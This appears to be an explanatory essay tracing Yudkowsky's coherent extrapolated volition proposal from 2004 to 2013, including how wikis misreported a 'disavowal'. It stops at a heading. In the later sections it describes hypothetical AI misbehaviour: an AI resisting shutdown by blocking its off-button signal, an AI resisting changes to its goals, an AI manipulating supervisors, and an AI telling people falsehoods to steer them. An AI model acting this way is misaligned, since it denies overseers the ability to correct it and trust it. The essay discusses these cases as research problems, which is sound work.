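# What Yudkowsky Dropped and What He Kept of Coherent Extrapolated Volition

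## What the 2004 proposal asked a first superintelligence to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as the goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An AI with this goal would do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky had already coined the phrase "friendly AI" for a superintelligence that reliably acts on human values, and CEV was his account of what such an AI would do. He has restated his position several times since, and the restatements are hard to follow without the original.

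Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By its own account, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It still intended to build the AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it stated its purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

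The essay first appeared on a wiki under the title "Collective Volition". In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that it described what a Friendly AI was supposed to do "if the Singularity Institute can get it running". He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence), he would assume that the whole species approved.

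### The diamond and the box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Although Fred's decision is for box A, Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows could tell Fred, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. Yudkowsky doesn't say which is best, only that giving Fred box A, as he literally requested, isn't helping him.

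Extrapolated volition applies the same idea to harder questions. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone wants to know what code he would choose for a Friendly AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he could become any of several different Freds, who would write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these future selves. But he already has some relevant wishes. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what either of those things is.

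Yudkowsky calls the procedure that would lead from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "the dynamic", and admits that in 2004 it amounts to "something complicated". He offers some rough measures of how far to trust its output. Spread is unpredictability, as when chance may determine whether you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a person who would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance you would agree as soon as you heard it, at medium distance you would first need long education and argument, and at long distance you would not understand it.

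### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition in what he calls poetic terms, then explains the definition phrase by phrase. "Knew more" means correcting Fred's factual beliefs and seeing what he then asks for, as in the diamond example.

"Thought faster" covers conclusions that people would reach with more time. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power, and notes that distance grows as the result gets harder for the present person to understand.

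Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", with an example in which Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become someone who hates nobody. Because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were, and he wants the AI to act on both.

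The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation should model how people change by dealing with one another, rather than treat each person alone. Yudkowsky wanted it to include the social forces that make people nicer. It could leave out social influences that people would judge not worth following. His example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

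People's wishes also govern the procedure itself. The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI has to settle whether Fred would want a given desire to count before it works out what he wants. A parallel phrase about interpretation lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

Asked how literally to take the proposal, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had them think for a year, or watched their opinions after fifty more years of growing up. He wanted the question to have a factual answer, so that an AI could estimate it like any other fact. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition, without being able to say what any one person would decide.

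### What it means for wishes to cohere

The extrapolation base, meaning the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, would be everyone then alive, about six billion people. Their extrapolated wishes would guide the AI only where they "cohere rather than interfere". This is not a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out an opposing minor, muddled preference held by 60%. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they back the wish with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

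Yudkowsky wanted "no" to carry further than "yes". Preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity into one particular future, and great distance should weaken an instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. It is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (In a passage that already declares the essay obsolete, two days on, he made these rules about influence optional.)

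Nothing in the procedure forces people to agree, and Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the required sense. He did expect some agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that people's goodwill would combine more easily than their hatred. For example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other have conflicting wishes, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, reinforce each other. If the first attempt produced no coherent answer, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try one other order of evaluation, and then accept failure. A young AI that found the results too chaotic would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

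### A starting point that humanity could replace

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning the procedure the AI starts with, which may then replace itself with whatever humanity turns out to want. The replacement might be a different superintelligence, a constitution or a legislative procedure. His most general version of the instruction to the AI is "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The programmers' first version has to work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, but it doesn't have to be right in every detail, since a decent first version can find a better second one.

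This is also why Yudkowsky refused to write moral rules into the machine. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he argues, and an AI built on ten commandments would override all the others, perhaps keeping people safe but taking away their liberty. The commandments would also make permanent the morality of the people who wrote them. He points to how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks which present habits will look as bad to our descendants.

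Yudkowsky also held that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to write a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Because they could not get him to include only Islam, they would give him the same advice, which he accepted.

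Yudkowsky argued against an AI that grants each person their own extrapolated wish because that choice could not be reversed. Humanity acting together could decide to switch to an individual system, but separate individual volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules that divide them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He accepted the risk that a selfish majority might win under the collective system, and he considered having a "Last Judge" look at the outcome before launch.

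### Getting there first

The essay proposes CEV as the goal for the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagines that the institute finds the money and the people, solves the technical problems and sets a superintelligence in motion before anyone else builds an AI that merely improves itself. Such an AI would rewrite its own code to become more capable, then use the added capability to rewrite it again. He worried most about rivals who were brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. Faster computers kept lowering the skill they would need to build something lethal, but did not make a Friendly AI easier to build. The plan did not include an intermediate machine that would do a smaller job while people worked out the rest.

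Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, took the plan literally. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he recalls arguing against it in 2004 and suggesting that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to raise human intelligence.

Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem in theory was designing a framework in which the goal the programmers install does what they think it does, and doesn't wipe out humanity. An AI that pursues presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its own score, and one that learned its job by making people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" as easier than designing the framework, and called keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself relatively straightforward. Until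 someone solves the framework problem, a designer's intentions make no difference to the outcome, and Yudkowsky compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the battle. On his mailing list he announced a charge of $10 for 48 hours of speculating about what CEV would decide. But he insisted that a project could fail just as easily by solving everything else and then giving the machine a bad task.

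Later texts describe this plan in terms that the 2004 essay doesn't use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work across most domains that humans can. The Alignment Forum entry on autonomous AGI defines a sovereign as an AI that acts in the world to pursue its own preferences without further steering from its users. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. Corrigibility means that an AI does not resist when its operators correct it, change it or shut it down.

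The AI in the 2004 essay is a sovereign. Its programmers may refuse to launch it, or halt it during development, but they may not adjust its output to suit themselves: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Yudkowsky thought they must at some point set it irrevocably in motion and have no special role from then on. He already knew the worry behind corrigibility. He recalls that when he first took the problem of AI goals seriously, at about twenty, he asked what would happen if the programmers got it wrong the first time. He saw that a self-modifying AI with a fixed utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the AI wants them, would not let anyone tamper with that function, so he looked for one that people could correct. CEV makes correction part of the goal itself. If humanity's extrapolated volition rejects the arrangement, the AI replaces itself with something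 people do want, or shuts down.

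## The 2004 essay calls itself obsolete, and later readers report a disavowal

In the essay's first paragraph, Yudkowsky writes that its information is current as of May 2004. He jokes that it shouldn't become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight. In a bracketed update, he reports that the insight took only two days, but adds that "the text here isn't too far from the mark."

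He comes back to the subject about ten pages later, in section 3.3, and sounds much less relaxed. "This essay is already obsolete!" he writes, and complains that nothing he has tried to write in three years still matched his thinking when he published it. He goes on to explain what he had changed his mind about, which is much less than the whole proposal, but someone who read only the complaint, or a summary of it, could easily conclude that he gave up CEV within days of proposing it.

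### An initial dynamic and a Nice Place to Live

Yudkowsky had conflated two roles for CEV. The first is an initial dynamic, which finds out what humanity wants and may then replace itself. The second is what he calls a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement in which people live in a world run by their collective volition. He writes that the two look alike but have different purposes and design requirements. An initial dynamic has to work out correctly what humanity wants and then give up control, while a place to live has to suit the people in it for as long as they stay.

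He liked the second idea, and thought CEV would work reasonably well with some additions, which he calls auxiliary dynamics. For example, humanity's volition would choose a small set of background rules for everyone and leave the details of people's lives alone. These rules would be like regularities of nature rather than laws that someone enforces. One existing rule is that people age, grow weaker and sicker, and die, which he describes as the opposite of what he would prefer. The rules should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time, and people should be able to understand them, predict their effects and use them. He thought this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

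But he didn't want the programmers to build any of this into the initial dynamic. Every addition makes the AI harder to build and is a guess that may be wrong. The additions only matter if humanity wants to live inside its own volition. They should also be unnecessary, because a starting procedure that is good enough to work out what people want can work out whether they want a few simple rules. He also warns that the additions are too much fun to speculate about.

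His other reason is that additions of this kind tend to be harder to remove than to add later. Suppose the programmers decide that the AI may never do anything that an ordinary person couldn't follow. That might be an attractive rule to live under, but the AI could add it later if people turned out to want it. If the programmers build it in and people turn out not to want it, the rule may prevent the AI from adopting a better procedure, because no ordinary person may be able to follow that procedure.

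Yudkowsky says he was "conflating the two purposes" when he originally wrote the essay. He repaired some of the text before publishing the final version. For example, he argues in a later section that an AI should take account of how people's morals will improve, and he notes in brackets that he had phrased this as an argument about a Nice Place to Live, but that it also applies to the initial dynamic.

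### Why he moved the rules on coherence and influence

The largest repair is to the rules in section 3.1 for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. In section 3.3, Yudkowsky says he now regards these rules as auxiliary dynamics of a Nice Place to Live.

The rules in section 3.1 cause trouble when the AI applies them to itself. If most people want a change and a determined minority doesn't, the rules produce something between the two, like a political compromise, which is a sensible way for people to share a world. But suppose the programmers got the AI's starting procedure badly wrong, and most people's extrapolated wishes favour a very different one while some favour the old one. The AI would move only part of the way, so some of the programmers' mistake would survive into the new procedure, which would then govern the next attempt to fix it. Yudkowsky complains that this leaves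 "too much inertia in the system", because it is too hard to get enough agreement for a large step away from whatever the programmers first wrote.

The rule that "no" requires less agreement than "yes" would make this worse, although he doesn't say so, because blocking a replacement for the AI would be easier than writing one. He meant the rule to guard against rash action by the AI, but it would also make the AI's first version harder to replace.

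A requirement to compromise is also hard to repeal. Yudkowsky calls it a meta-rule, meaning a rule about how to make rules, so people who wanted to stop compromising would first have to compromise on how to stop. He says he would wish to live in a world that required compromise when people write rules, but not when they write meta-rules.

His solution is that a "sufficiently strong win" might be allowed to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The starting version may include the old rules only if they don't slow the system down, demand an unrealistic degree of unanimity, or otherwise make it difficult to write a coherent procedure on the next round. The principle is that an initial dynamic shouldn't start with irreversible steps already taken. He had used the same principle to reject an AI that gives each person their own separate volition.

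Yudkowsky had already accepted the risk of a selfish majority, and this change makes that risk larger. The old rules gave some protection to small groups with strong, clear preferences. If a strong enough win can rewrite everything, it can also remove that protection. Yudkowsky doesn't say how strong a win would have to be.

It also raises the question of what "coherent" still means if the rules on coherence are optional. Yudkowsky gives one answer in a remark quoted without a date on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. He says the word means that the AI should act only on whatever parts of a person's extrapolated volition are coherent, without implying that all of it will be, and should keep acceptable options open where the extrapolation could settle in more than one place. An AI could follow that instruction without the particular weights and thresholds of section 3.1.

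Section 3.3 leaves the rest of the proposal in place, and the revision gives the programmers' first version even less influence over what comes after it. Yudkowsky still expects an attempt that can't predict human moral judgements to fail early and do no harm.

### "I may scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely"

The strongest evidence for a disavowal is the note that ends the section. Yudkowsky says he left the passage in the final version to show that he was still working on these issues, then adds, "For all I know, I may scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005." He doesn't mention giving up CEV itself in either of his earlier remarks about obsolescence, and here he mentions it only as something he might do the following year.

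It fits with how unfinished Yudkowsky considered the theory. He uses spread, muddle and distance to measure how far to trust an extrapolation, but he calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant. He is also still pondering a problem with the order in which the AI works things out. The AI is supposed to look ahead for things that people will regret, but its own actions will be one of the main forces shaping that future. Its predictions and actions therefore depend on each other, and the calculation could go round forever. He allows that the technical challenge may be too hard, and that the problems he is still working on may be "impossible or ill-defined". He says he won't trust any design until he sees it work.

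At the same time, he writes that he didn't choose CEV lightly, and describes it as the end of a journey that began when he asked himself what he should care about. He is publishing the essay, he says, because he considers it one of his responsibilities to describe his current plans in case he solves the harder problems. So in 2004 he was attached to the idea, unsure whether anyone could build it, and prepared to drop it for something better, which is ordinary for a research proposal.

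MIRI kept Yudkowsky's essay on its website. In a copy archived in December 2023, the title page has the title, his name, a citation and a line about the institute's former name, but no notice that the essay is outdated.

### From an obsolete essay to an obsolete idea

The claim that Yudkowsky quickly gave up CEV comes in large part from one sentence on the LessWrong wiki: "Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004." The next sentence quotes his "principled distinction" between an initial dynamic and a Nice Place to Live, and says his essay essentially conflated the two definitions. The site's older wiki included the same statement, and it was still on the page in April 2025.

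The wiki's first sentence changes Yudkowsky's meaning by applying "obsolete" to CEV, when he applied it to the essay. The second is close to the essay, although he wrote of two purposes, not two definitions. The editors also left out the rules he had reclassified and his comment that the text was still close to the mark. Without those details, readers will find it hard to see why confusing two purposes would make an idea obsolete, and may well assume a deeper failure.

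The sentence's placement encourages that assumption, because it comes in a paragraph on the main problems with CEV, right after the point that human values may not converge. Someone reading quickly would think Yudkowsky had decided they don't. In section 3.3, however, he worried that the AI might require too much agreement before it let people improve on the programmers' work.

Another quotation in the same paragraph is out of context. As evidence that CEV would be very hard to implement, the wiki's editors quote Yudkowsky's remark that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". In the essay, the remark is about trying to extrapolate volition by writing an ordinary computer program with ordinary programming skills. Yudkowsky was explaining why he had ruled out that method and proposed to teach the job to a generally intelligent AI instead. He did think CEV would be difficult.

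Wikipedia's article on CEV went further, citing only the LessWrong page. The 2025 version said that Yudkowsky had developed reservations "over time" and had come to regard the concept as outdated. It also said he had cautioned people against "conflating" CEV with a practical plan for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. By March 2026, editors had changed the timing to say that he described the concept as outdated "almost immediately after publishing the idea in 2004", though they kept the heading "Yudkowsky's later view" and the warning about a practical strategy.

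The newer wording is more accurate about the date, since the 2025 version suggests a change of mind that took years, and the LessWrong page gave no evidence of that. But both versions call the concept outdated, though Yudkowsky said this of the essay, and both report a warning that isn't in the cited source. The word "conflating" probably comes from the wiki's sentence about the two purposes. Yudkowsky admitted that he had confused a starting procedure with a permanent home. Wikipedia instead says he warns other people not to confuse a philosophical ideal with a practical plan.

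He could hardly have given that warning in 2004, because CEV was then part of his practical plan. The article's description resembles his later position, when he advised against giving this goal to the first advanced AI. An editor may have known that position and attributed it to the wrong source. However, a reader who combines the description with the 2026 date would conclude that he abandoned the plan in the year he proposed it.

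As of its 17 April 2026 edit, the LessWrong page on Yudkowsky's proposal no longer includes the sentence about obsolescence, nor does Wikipedia's article still have the section on his later view.

### An argument over the word "disavowed"

The sentence helped start an argument before it disappeared. On 2 January 2026 the LessWrong user Towards_Keeperhood (2026) published *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introductory series on AI alignment. The post considers what might happen if developers successfully trained an AI to be helpful and it then became superintelligent. Helpfulness, on this account, is mainly a property of actions, such as answering a request well. A superintelligence would rank whole futures of the universe, and it isn't clear which future would be the most helpful. The author concludes that a goal that still works for ranking futures would need to be something like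 CEV.

The post's version of CEV differs a little from the 2004 essay's. There may be many ways to work out what a person would want if they were smarter, and these may give different answers, so the AI would try several and act on what the answers have in common. It would then do the same across different people. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes CEV as complex, not yet clearly specified and not a goal for the near term. Its author has the impression that people often use the name as a placeholder for whatever the right specification turns out to be.

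One commenter who liked the post wrote that any mention of CEV should say that its creator "almost immediately disavowed it". They added that nobody really defended the idea, and cited the LessWrong wiki. They thought the "long reflection" better described what people now hope for. In that proposal, humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time deciding what it values, which leaves more of the decision to living people than CEV does.

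Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had "definitely not" disavowed CEV, and that there was no disavowal on the wiki page the first commenter had linked to. They guessed that the commenter had misunderstood Yudkowsky's advice not to try CEV first, and quoted two passages in which he gives it. They were also happy to defend CEV themselves, both as a picture of what a good outcome would look like and as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out. People might settle on CEV as a fair way to share what AI produces.

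The two commenters were partly talking about different pages. LessWrong has two wiki entries on CEV, a long one that defends it as a goal for AI and a short one that contained the sentence about obsolescence. The first commenter had linked to the long entry but was remembering the short one. Another reply quoted the sentence.

The defender thought this description was weird. In the comments on *What Values May an AI Learn?*, they posted the opening paragraph of section 3.3, which they took to be the full passage behind it. There Yudkowsky says that the purpose of an initial dynamic is to ask what solution we want. The defender couldn't tell where the line about conflating two definitions had come from. It appears further down the same section, two sentences after the distinction that the wiki quotes, so the wiki had better support on this detail than the defender realised. But the passage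 they missed doesn't contain a disavowal either, and it would have helped their case because it shows how limited the change was.

The first commenter then withdrew the claim. They couldn't remember where they had read it, the wiki gave no source, and "disavowed" was "probably the wrong term". They said they had never seen a full defence of CEV. Since Yudkowsky didn't defend it and they shared his views, they had assumed most other people would agree.

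They did keep one objection to CEV itself, that extrapolating people in different directions or idealising them in different ways would give different answers. The post tries to deal with this by acting only where the methods agree, but somebody still has to choose which methods to include, and a different selection could leave a different area of agreement. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was to extrapolate people as they would wish. That also needs some first method for finding out what they wish, and the commenter's objection amounts to doubting whether different first methods would give the same result.

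The claim that nobody defends CEV held up less well. On 18 April 2026, a few hours after editing the wiki page, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He uses CEV to mean what one person would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to hold on to power, and could become wiser and learn any fact. Habryka argues that even Putin would probably create a good future under those conditions, or at least a better one than an AI with inhuman values would. He thinks that dictators commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and that their positions select more for competence than for cruelty.

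Several commenters disagreed. One argued that some people enjoy having others at their mercy, and might still want this however much they reflected. The same commenter added that, as far as they could recall, the original proposal was to extrapolate humanity as a whole. Habryka still thought it important to include a wide range of people in anything like a CEV process. Twenty-two years after the essay, he and his critics were treating CEV as worth arguing about.

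In the January thread, the person who found the wiki's sentence also doubted how much it mattered. They no longer remembered the 2004 paper well and thought the meaning of CEV might have changed since. They wrote that, either way, Yudkowsky's later statements about CEV should count for more than what he said in 2004.

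## Yudkowsky's own statements between 2004 and 2014

In December 2010, more than six years after the essay, Yudkowsky was still suggesting amendments to CEV and writing about it as part of his plans. By October 2013 he had put it aside for the time being. He said in a meeting that month that CEV was "kind of already off to the side" because it was too difficult to do at that point, according to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

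### Wanting and deciding

Yudkowsky first clarified the essay within weeks of its release, on his mailing list, SL4. A reader, Michael Roy Ames, found it confusing to talk about collective volition *doing* something. Ames took it to be data that the AI would consult to find out what humans want before working out how to achieve it. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2004) agreed that his wording was confusing, but said he was "describing a confusing thing". He held that the volition does act, and that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition."

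Treating people's wishes as data is dangerous. Suppose everyone has a utility function, and programmers tell an AI to satisfy all of these functions as fully as possible. The AI could do this by changing people so that their wishes are easy to satisfy. It would be better to copy the utility functions into the AI, so that it wants what people want and doesn't merely want their wishes to be satisfied.

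This still isn't good enough, because people don't have utility functions. They also face choices that are hard to describe in those terms, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good enough one. Yudkowsky therefore treated a person as a process that produces decisions, and a utility function as a rough summary of that process. He pointed out that the original mathematics of expected utility also starts from decisions. If someone's decisions meet certain consistency conditions, a mathematician can deduce from them what that person wants. The AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is a more general question than what extrapolated humankind would want. He wasn't sure how to define any of this formally.

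According to Yudkowsky, if the AI works correctly, switching it on is the same as letting humanity's volition act. That volition also makes the decisions about the AI's own code. This restates the essay's initial dynamic in stricter terms. It leaves no place for an operator outside the AI to give it orders, because any instruction from the programmers would either match what humanity would decide or interfere with that decision.

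### A warning that stops at 2003

Yudkowsky wrote on his homepage that most of his old writing was "horrifically obsolete". He advised readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". He didn't mention 2004, the year of the CEV essay, so the warning doesn't cover it.

The years Yudkowsky chose, like CEV itself, come after he changed his mind about morality. As a young man he had reasoned that if there is a moral truth, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if there isn't, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than this one, so he should build the AI either way. He abandoned this argument in the early 2000s. One of his readers explained the flaw by imagining two identical superintelligences, except that a gnome at the start of the second one's decision procedure changes "maximize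 value" to "minimize value". Both are equally clever but they do opposite things, so cleverness alone doesn't make an AI good.

Yudkowsky could be blunt about work he had given up, such as *Creating Friendly AI*, his long treatment of the subject from 2001. About ten years later, people in the LessWrong thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* discussed whether it was still worth reading, and one reported that Yudkowsky said no. Another wrote that CEV had largely replaced it, and that the institute's thinking clustered around "CEV-like ideas". According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of a 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky himself called *Creating Friendly AI* "horrible" but said nothing like that about CEV.

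### A veto for the institute's donors

Yudkowsky's December 2010 comment came in a LessWrong discussion in which a reader asked whether anyone had made CEV more concrete since 2004. The reader learned of one other paper and asked if that was really all there was. Someone else suspected that the institute wouldn't discuss CEV honestly, since anything sensible it could say would be politically risky. Yudkowsky replied that he had been transparent about CEV and intended to stay that way.

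The person who had mentioned the minefield then asked whether this included his wish to run CEV on the whole of humanity. They found the idea scary, and saw no good reason to think that they or the people they cared about would survive it. Yudkowsky answered that he had been "looking favorably" on a yes-or-no veto over the entire process, held by an AI's extrapolation of what the institute's donors would jointly want. Each donor's weight would depend on the percentage of income they had given, or on some other measure of effort, so someone who gave a tenth of a small salary would count as much as a millionaire who gave a tenth of their income. The donors could say "No" once but would have no control over details.

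Yudkowsky noticed that a process with information about the veto might optimize for an outcome just good enough to avoid it, so he would have to amend CEV to prevent this.

The veto is hard to reconcile with the essay's principle that the people who build the AI deserve no more say than anyone else. It would give donors a power that the rest of humanity lacked, though only the power to block. The essay had already considered one such exception, the Last Judge, and Yudkowsky's later account of CEV includes a three-stage check. But he didn't think a badly behaved majority was the most likely disaster. He told anyone who considered him an idiot to worry that he would be the first idiot to finish an AI and kill everybody at once, rather than worry about "my plans going right enough to go wrong in complicated ways".

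Another reader disliked the idea of experts perfecting a system and then imposing it without feedback from the people it was supposed to help. The respondent, very probably Yudkowsky again, compared this objection to feeling safer in a car than in an aeroplane. Many people would be more comfortable with "a genie that took orders" than with an AI that extrapolated their wishes, the respondent wrote, adding, "Until they died, I mean." The respondent argued that feedback is only a form of information, and that an AI could predict most of it. The respondent accepted that people might want to make some choices themselves even if an AI could foresee the result, but otherwise did not treat an AI that took orders as the safer option. Yudkowsky later recommended building something close to such an AI first.

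### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the institute. His second objection was that the institute seemed to neglect a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It displays a route, and he can follow it or not.

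Karnofsky sketched a much more general program on the same lines. It would work out what the user wanted, predict the outcome of every possible action, score the outcomes and report the best action without carrying it out. The user could look through the predicted consequences before deciding. At the 2013 meeting Karnofsky denied having proposed that anyone build this, and said he had offered it as an example of a range of possibilities the institute ought to engage with. Yudkowsky told him it had sounded a lot more like "we should build an AI this way."

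Yudkowsky wrote the institute's reply on this point, with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser, its director, and Carl Shulman. He argued that the proposal sounds much simpler in English than it would be in mathematics. Even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes, and a general planner certainly couldn't check all possible actions. It would need clever search methods, and it would have to invent new ones to find better plans than humans do. His example was the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, then another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. He argued that a planner able to beat that record would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so it would no longer much resemble Google Maps.

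Yudkowsky also did not think that showing the plan to a human would make it safe. If the AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could verify for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. Programmers might respond by telling the AI to prefer plans that people understand, and Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of where this could lead. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI accurately replies that he will soon die of it. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the AI's goals include good outcomes but not accurate explanations, it might instead tell people something false that leads them to do what it considers best.

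These arguments were meant to show that a tool isn't automatically safe. Yudkowsky left open whether it might still be the best design. His main conclusion was that the world needed specialists who could compare the options. He complained that Karnofsky saw these specialists as people who learn to produce an "agent" that implements CEV, and called this "something of a straw view". In the discussion that followed, one of his two contributors wrote that a "self-improving CEV-maximizing agent" was "just one approach under consideration".

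By 2012, the institute was no longer presenting CEV as its settled plan for a first system, but Yudkowsky still used it as a reason for hope. Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best experts checked a Friendly AI's design. Yudkowsky answered that the human mind is complicated but not infinitely so, and asked whether Karnofsky had allowed for designs that can detect their own mistakes about goals, as CEV is meant to. He didn't say what the first AI should be told to do.

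### "Kind of already off to the side"

Karnofsky called the October 2013 meeting because he kept hearing complaints about MIRI's strategy from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Both men attended. CEV came up after Steinhardt described programs that learn a person's goals by watching them drive. Yudkowsky said that if he saw a gradual commercial path to CEV, he would set CEV aside and expect industry to work it out, then added that he had more or less done so already. Taken alone, the remark is about what MIRI was researching that year. He gave difficulty as his reason and didn't criticise CEV as a goal.

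Yudkowsky also explained why industry wouldn't develop what CEV requires by accident. Karnofsky asked whether an AI that understood people would naturally learn the difference between what makes them say "Yay" and what they would call flourishing on reflection. Yudkowsky thought not. He gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To get humans out of its way, it would have to know how they form beliefs and how to fool them. But people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the AI would have no reason to work out what someone would want without that quirk. He said that working this out was a very simple case of what CEV requires, and that nothing in ordinary prediction would lead an AI to do it.

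Later in the meeting Karnofsky objected that everyone seemed to assume they would one day hand an AI its goal and "hit go". Amodei mentioned another approach, in which an AI explains its output and keeps asking humans for feedback. Yudkowsky's answer, recorded in Open Philanthropy's transcript, was closer to his later advice than anything he had said before. He found it very plausible that researchers would reach an interim stage, absent from the 2004 plan, where they basically knew what CEV looked like but didn't trust themselves to get it right on the first attempt. They would then weaken the design and put humans in the loop. He said they should use whatever power this gave them to get out of that stage, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy".

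At this point he was describing a possibility, and he remained very suspicious of anyone who hoped human supervision would let them skip the philosophy. He compared them to people who try to write a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work given infinite computing power. He said the AI would manipulate its supervisors and that "manipulation" is hard to define for a machine. Muehlhauser added that you would need to know something like CEV before you could discuss what counts as manipulation. On this view, researchers would need much of the theory of CEV just to build the weakened version safely.

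Yudkowsky also expected supervision to end. In a mature theory, humans would check the AI at many points during development, until a calculation showed that further supervision would be worse than pressing "the big green Run button". He still doubted that a powerful planner could be less than autonomous. He said that wanting an AI that plans for you but isn't a sovereign is like wanting it to be both blue and not blue. He thought an AI without goals might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

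Despite this, he was already working on a problem that matters mainly if humans are to keep control. He challenged Steinhardt to describe an AI that rewrites its own code and has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Suppose the AI wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. If someone switches it off, the stack will be shorter, so it has a reason to stop them. Steinhardt suggested an AI that maximises its goal under a fixed rule that it always shuts down on receiving a signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would obey the rule but put a hand in front of the button so that the signal never came, and Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would protect the button from stray lasers but not from its programmers, and he didn't know how to build one. In 2004 he had made correction part of what the AI wants, but now he was looking for an AI that would accept correction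 even if it wanted something else.

Yudkowsky therefore changed his mind between December 2010 and October 2013, and his 2012 reply is too noncommittal to narrow this much further. He doesn't announce a new plan in any of these exchanges or say when he adopted one. His view had changed only partly even by October 2013, when he could picture a supervised AI coming first but didn't yet recommend it.

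### Bostrom's four types

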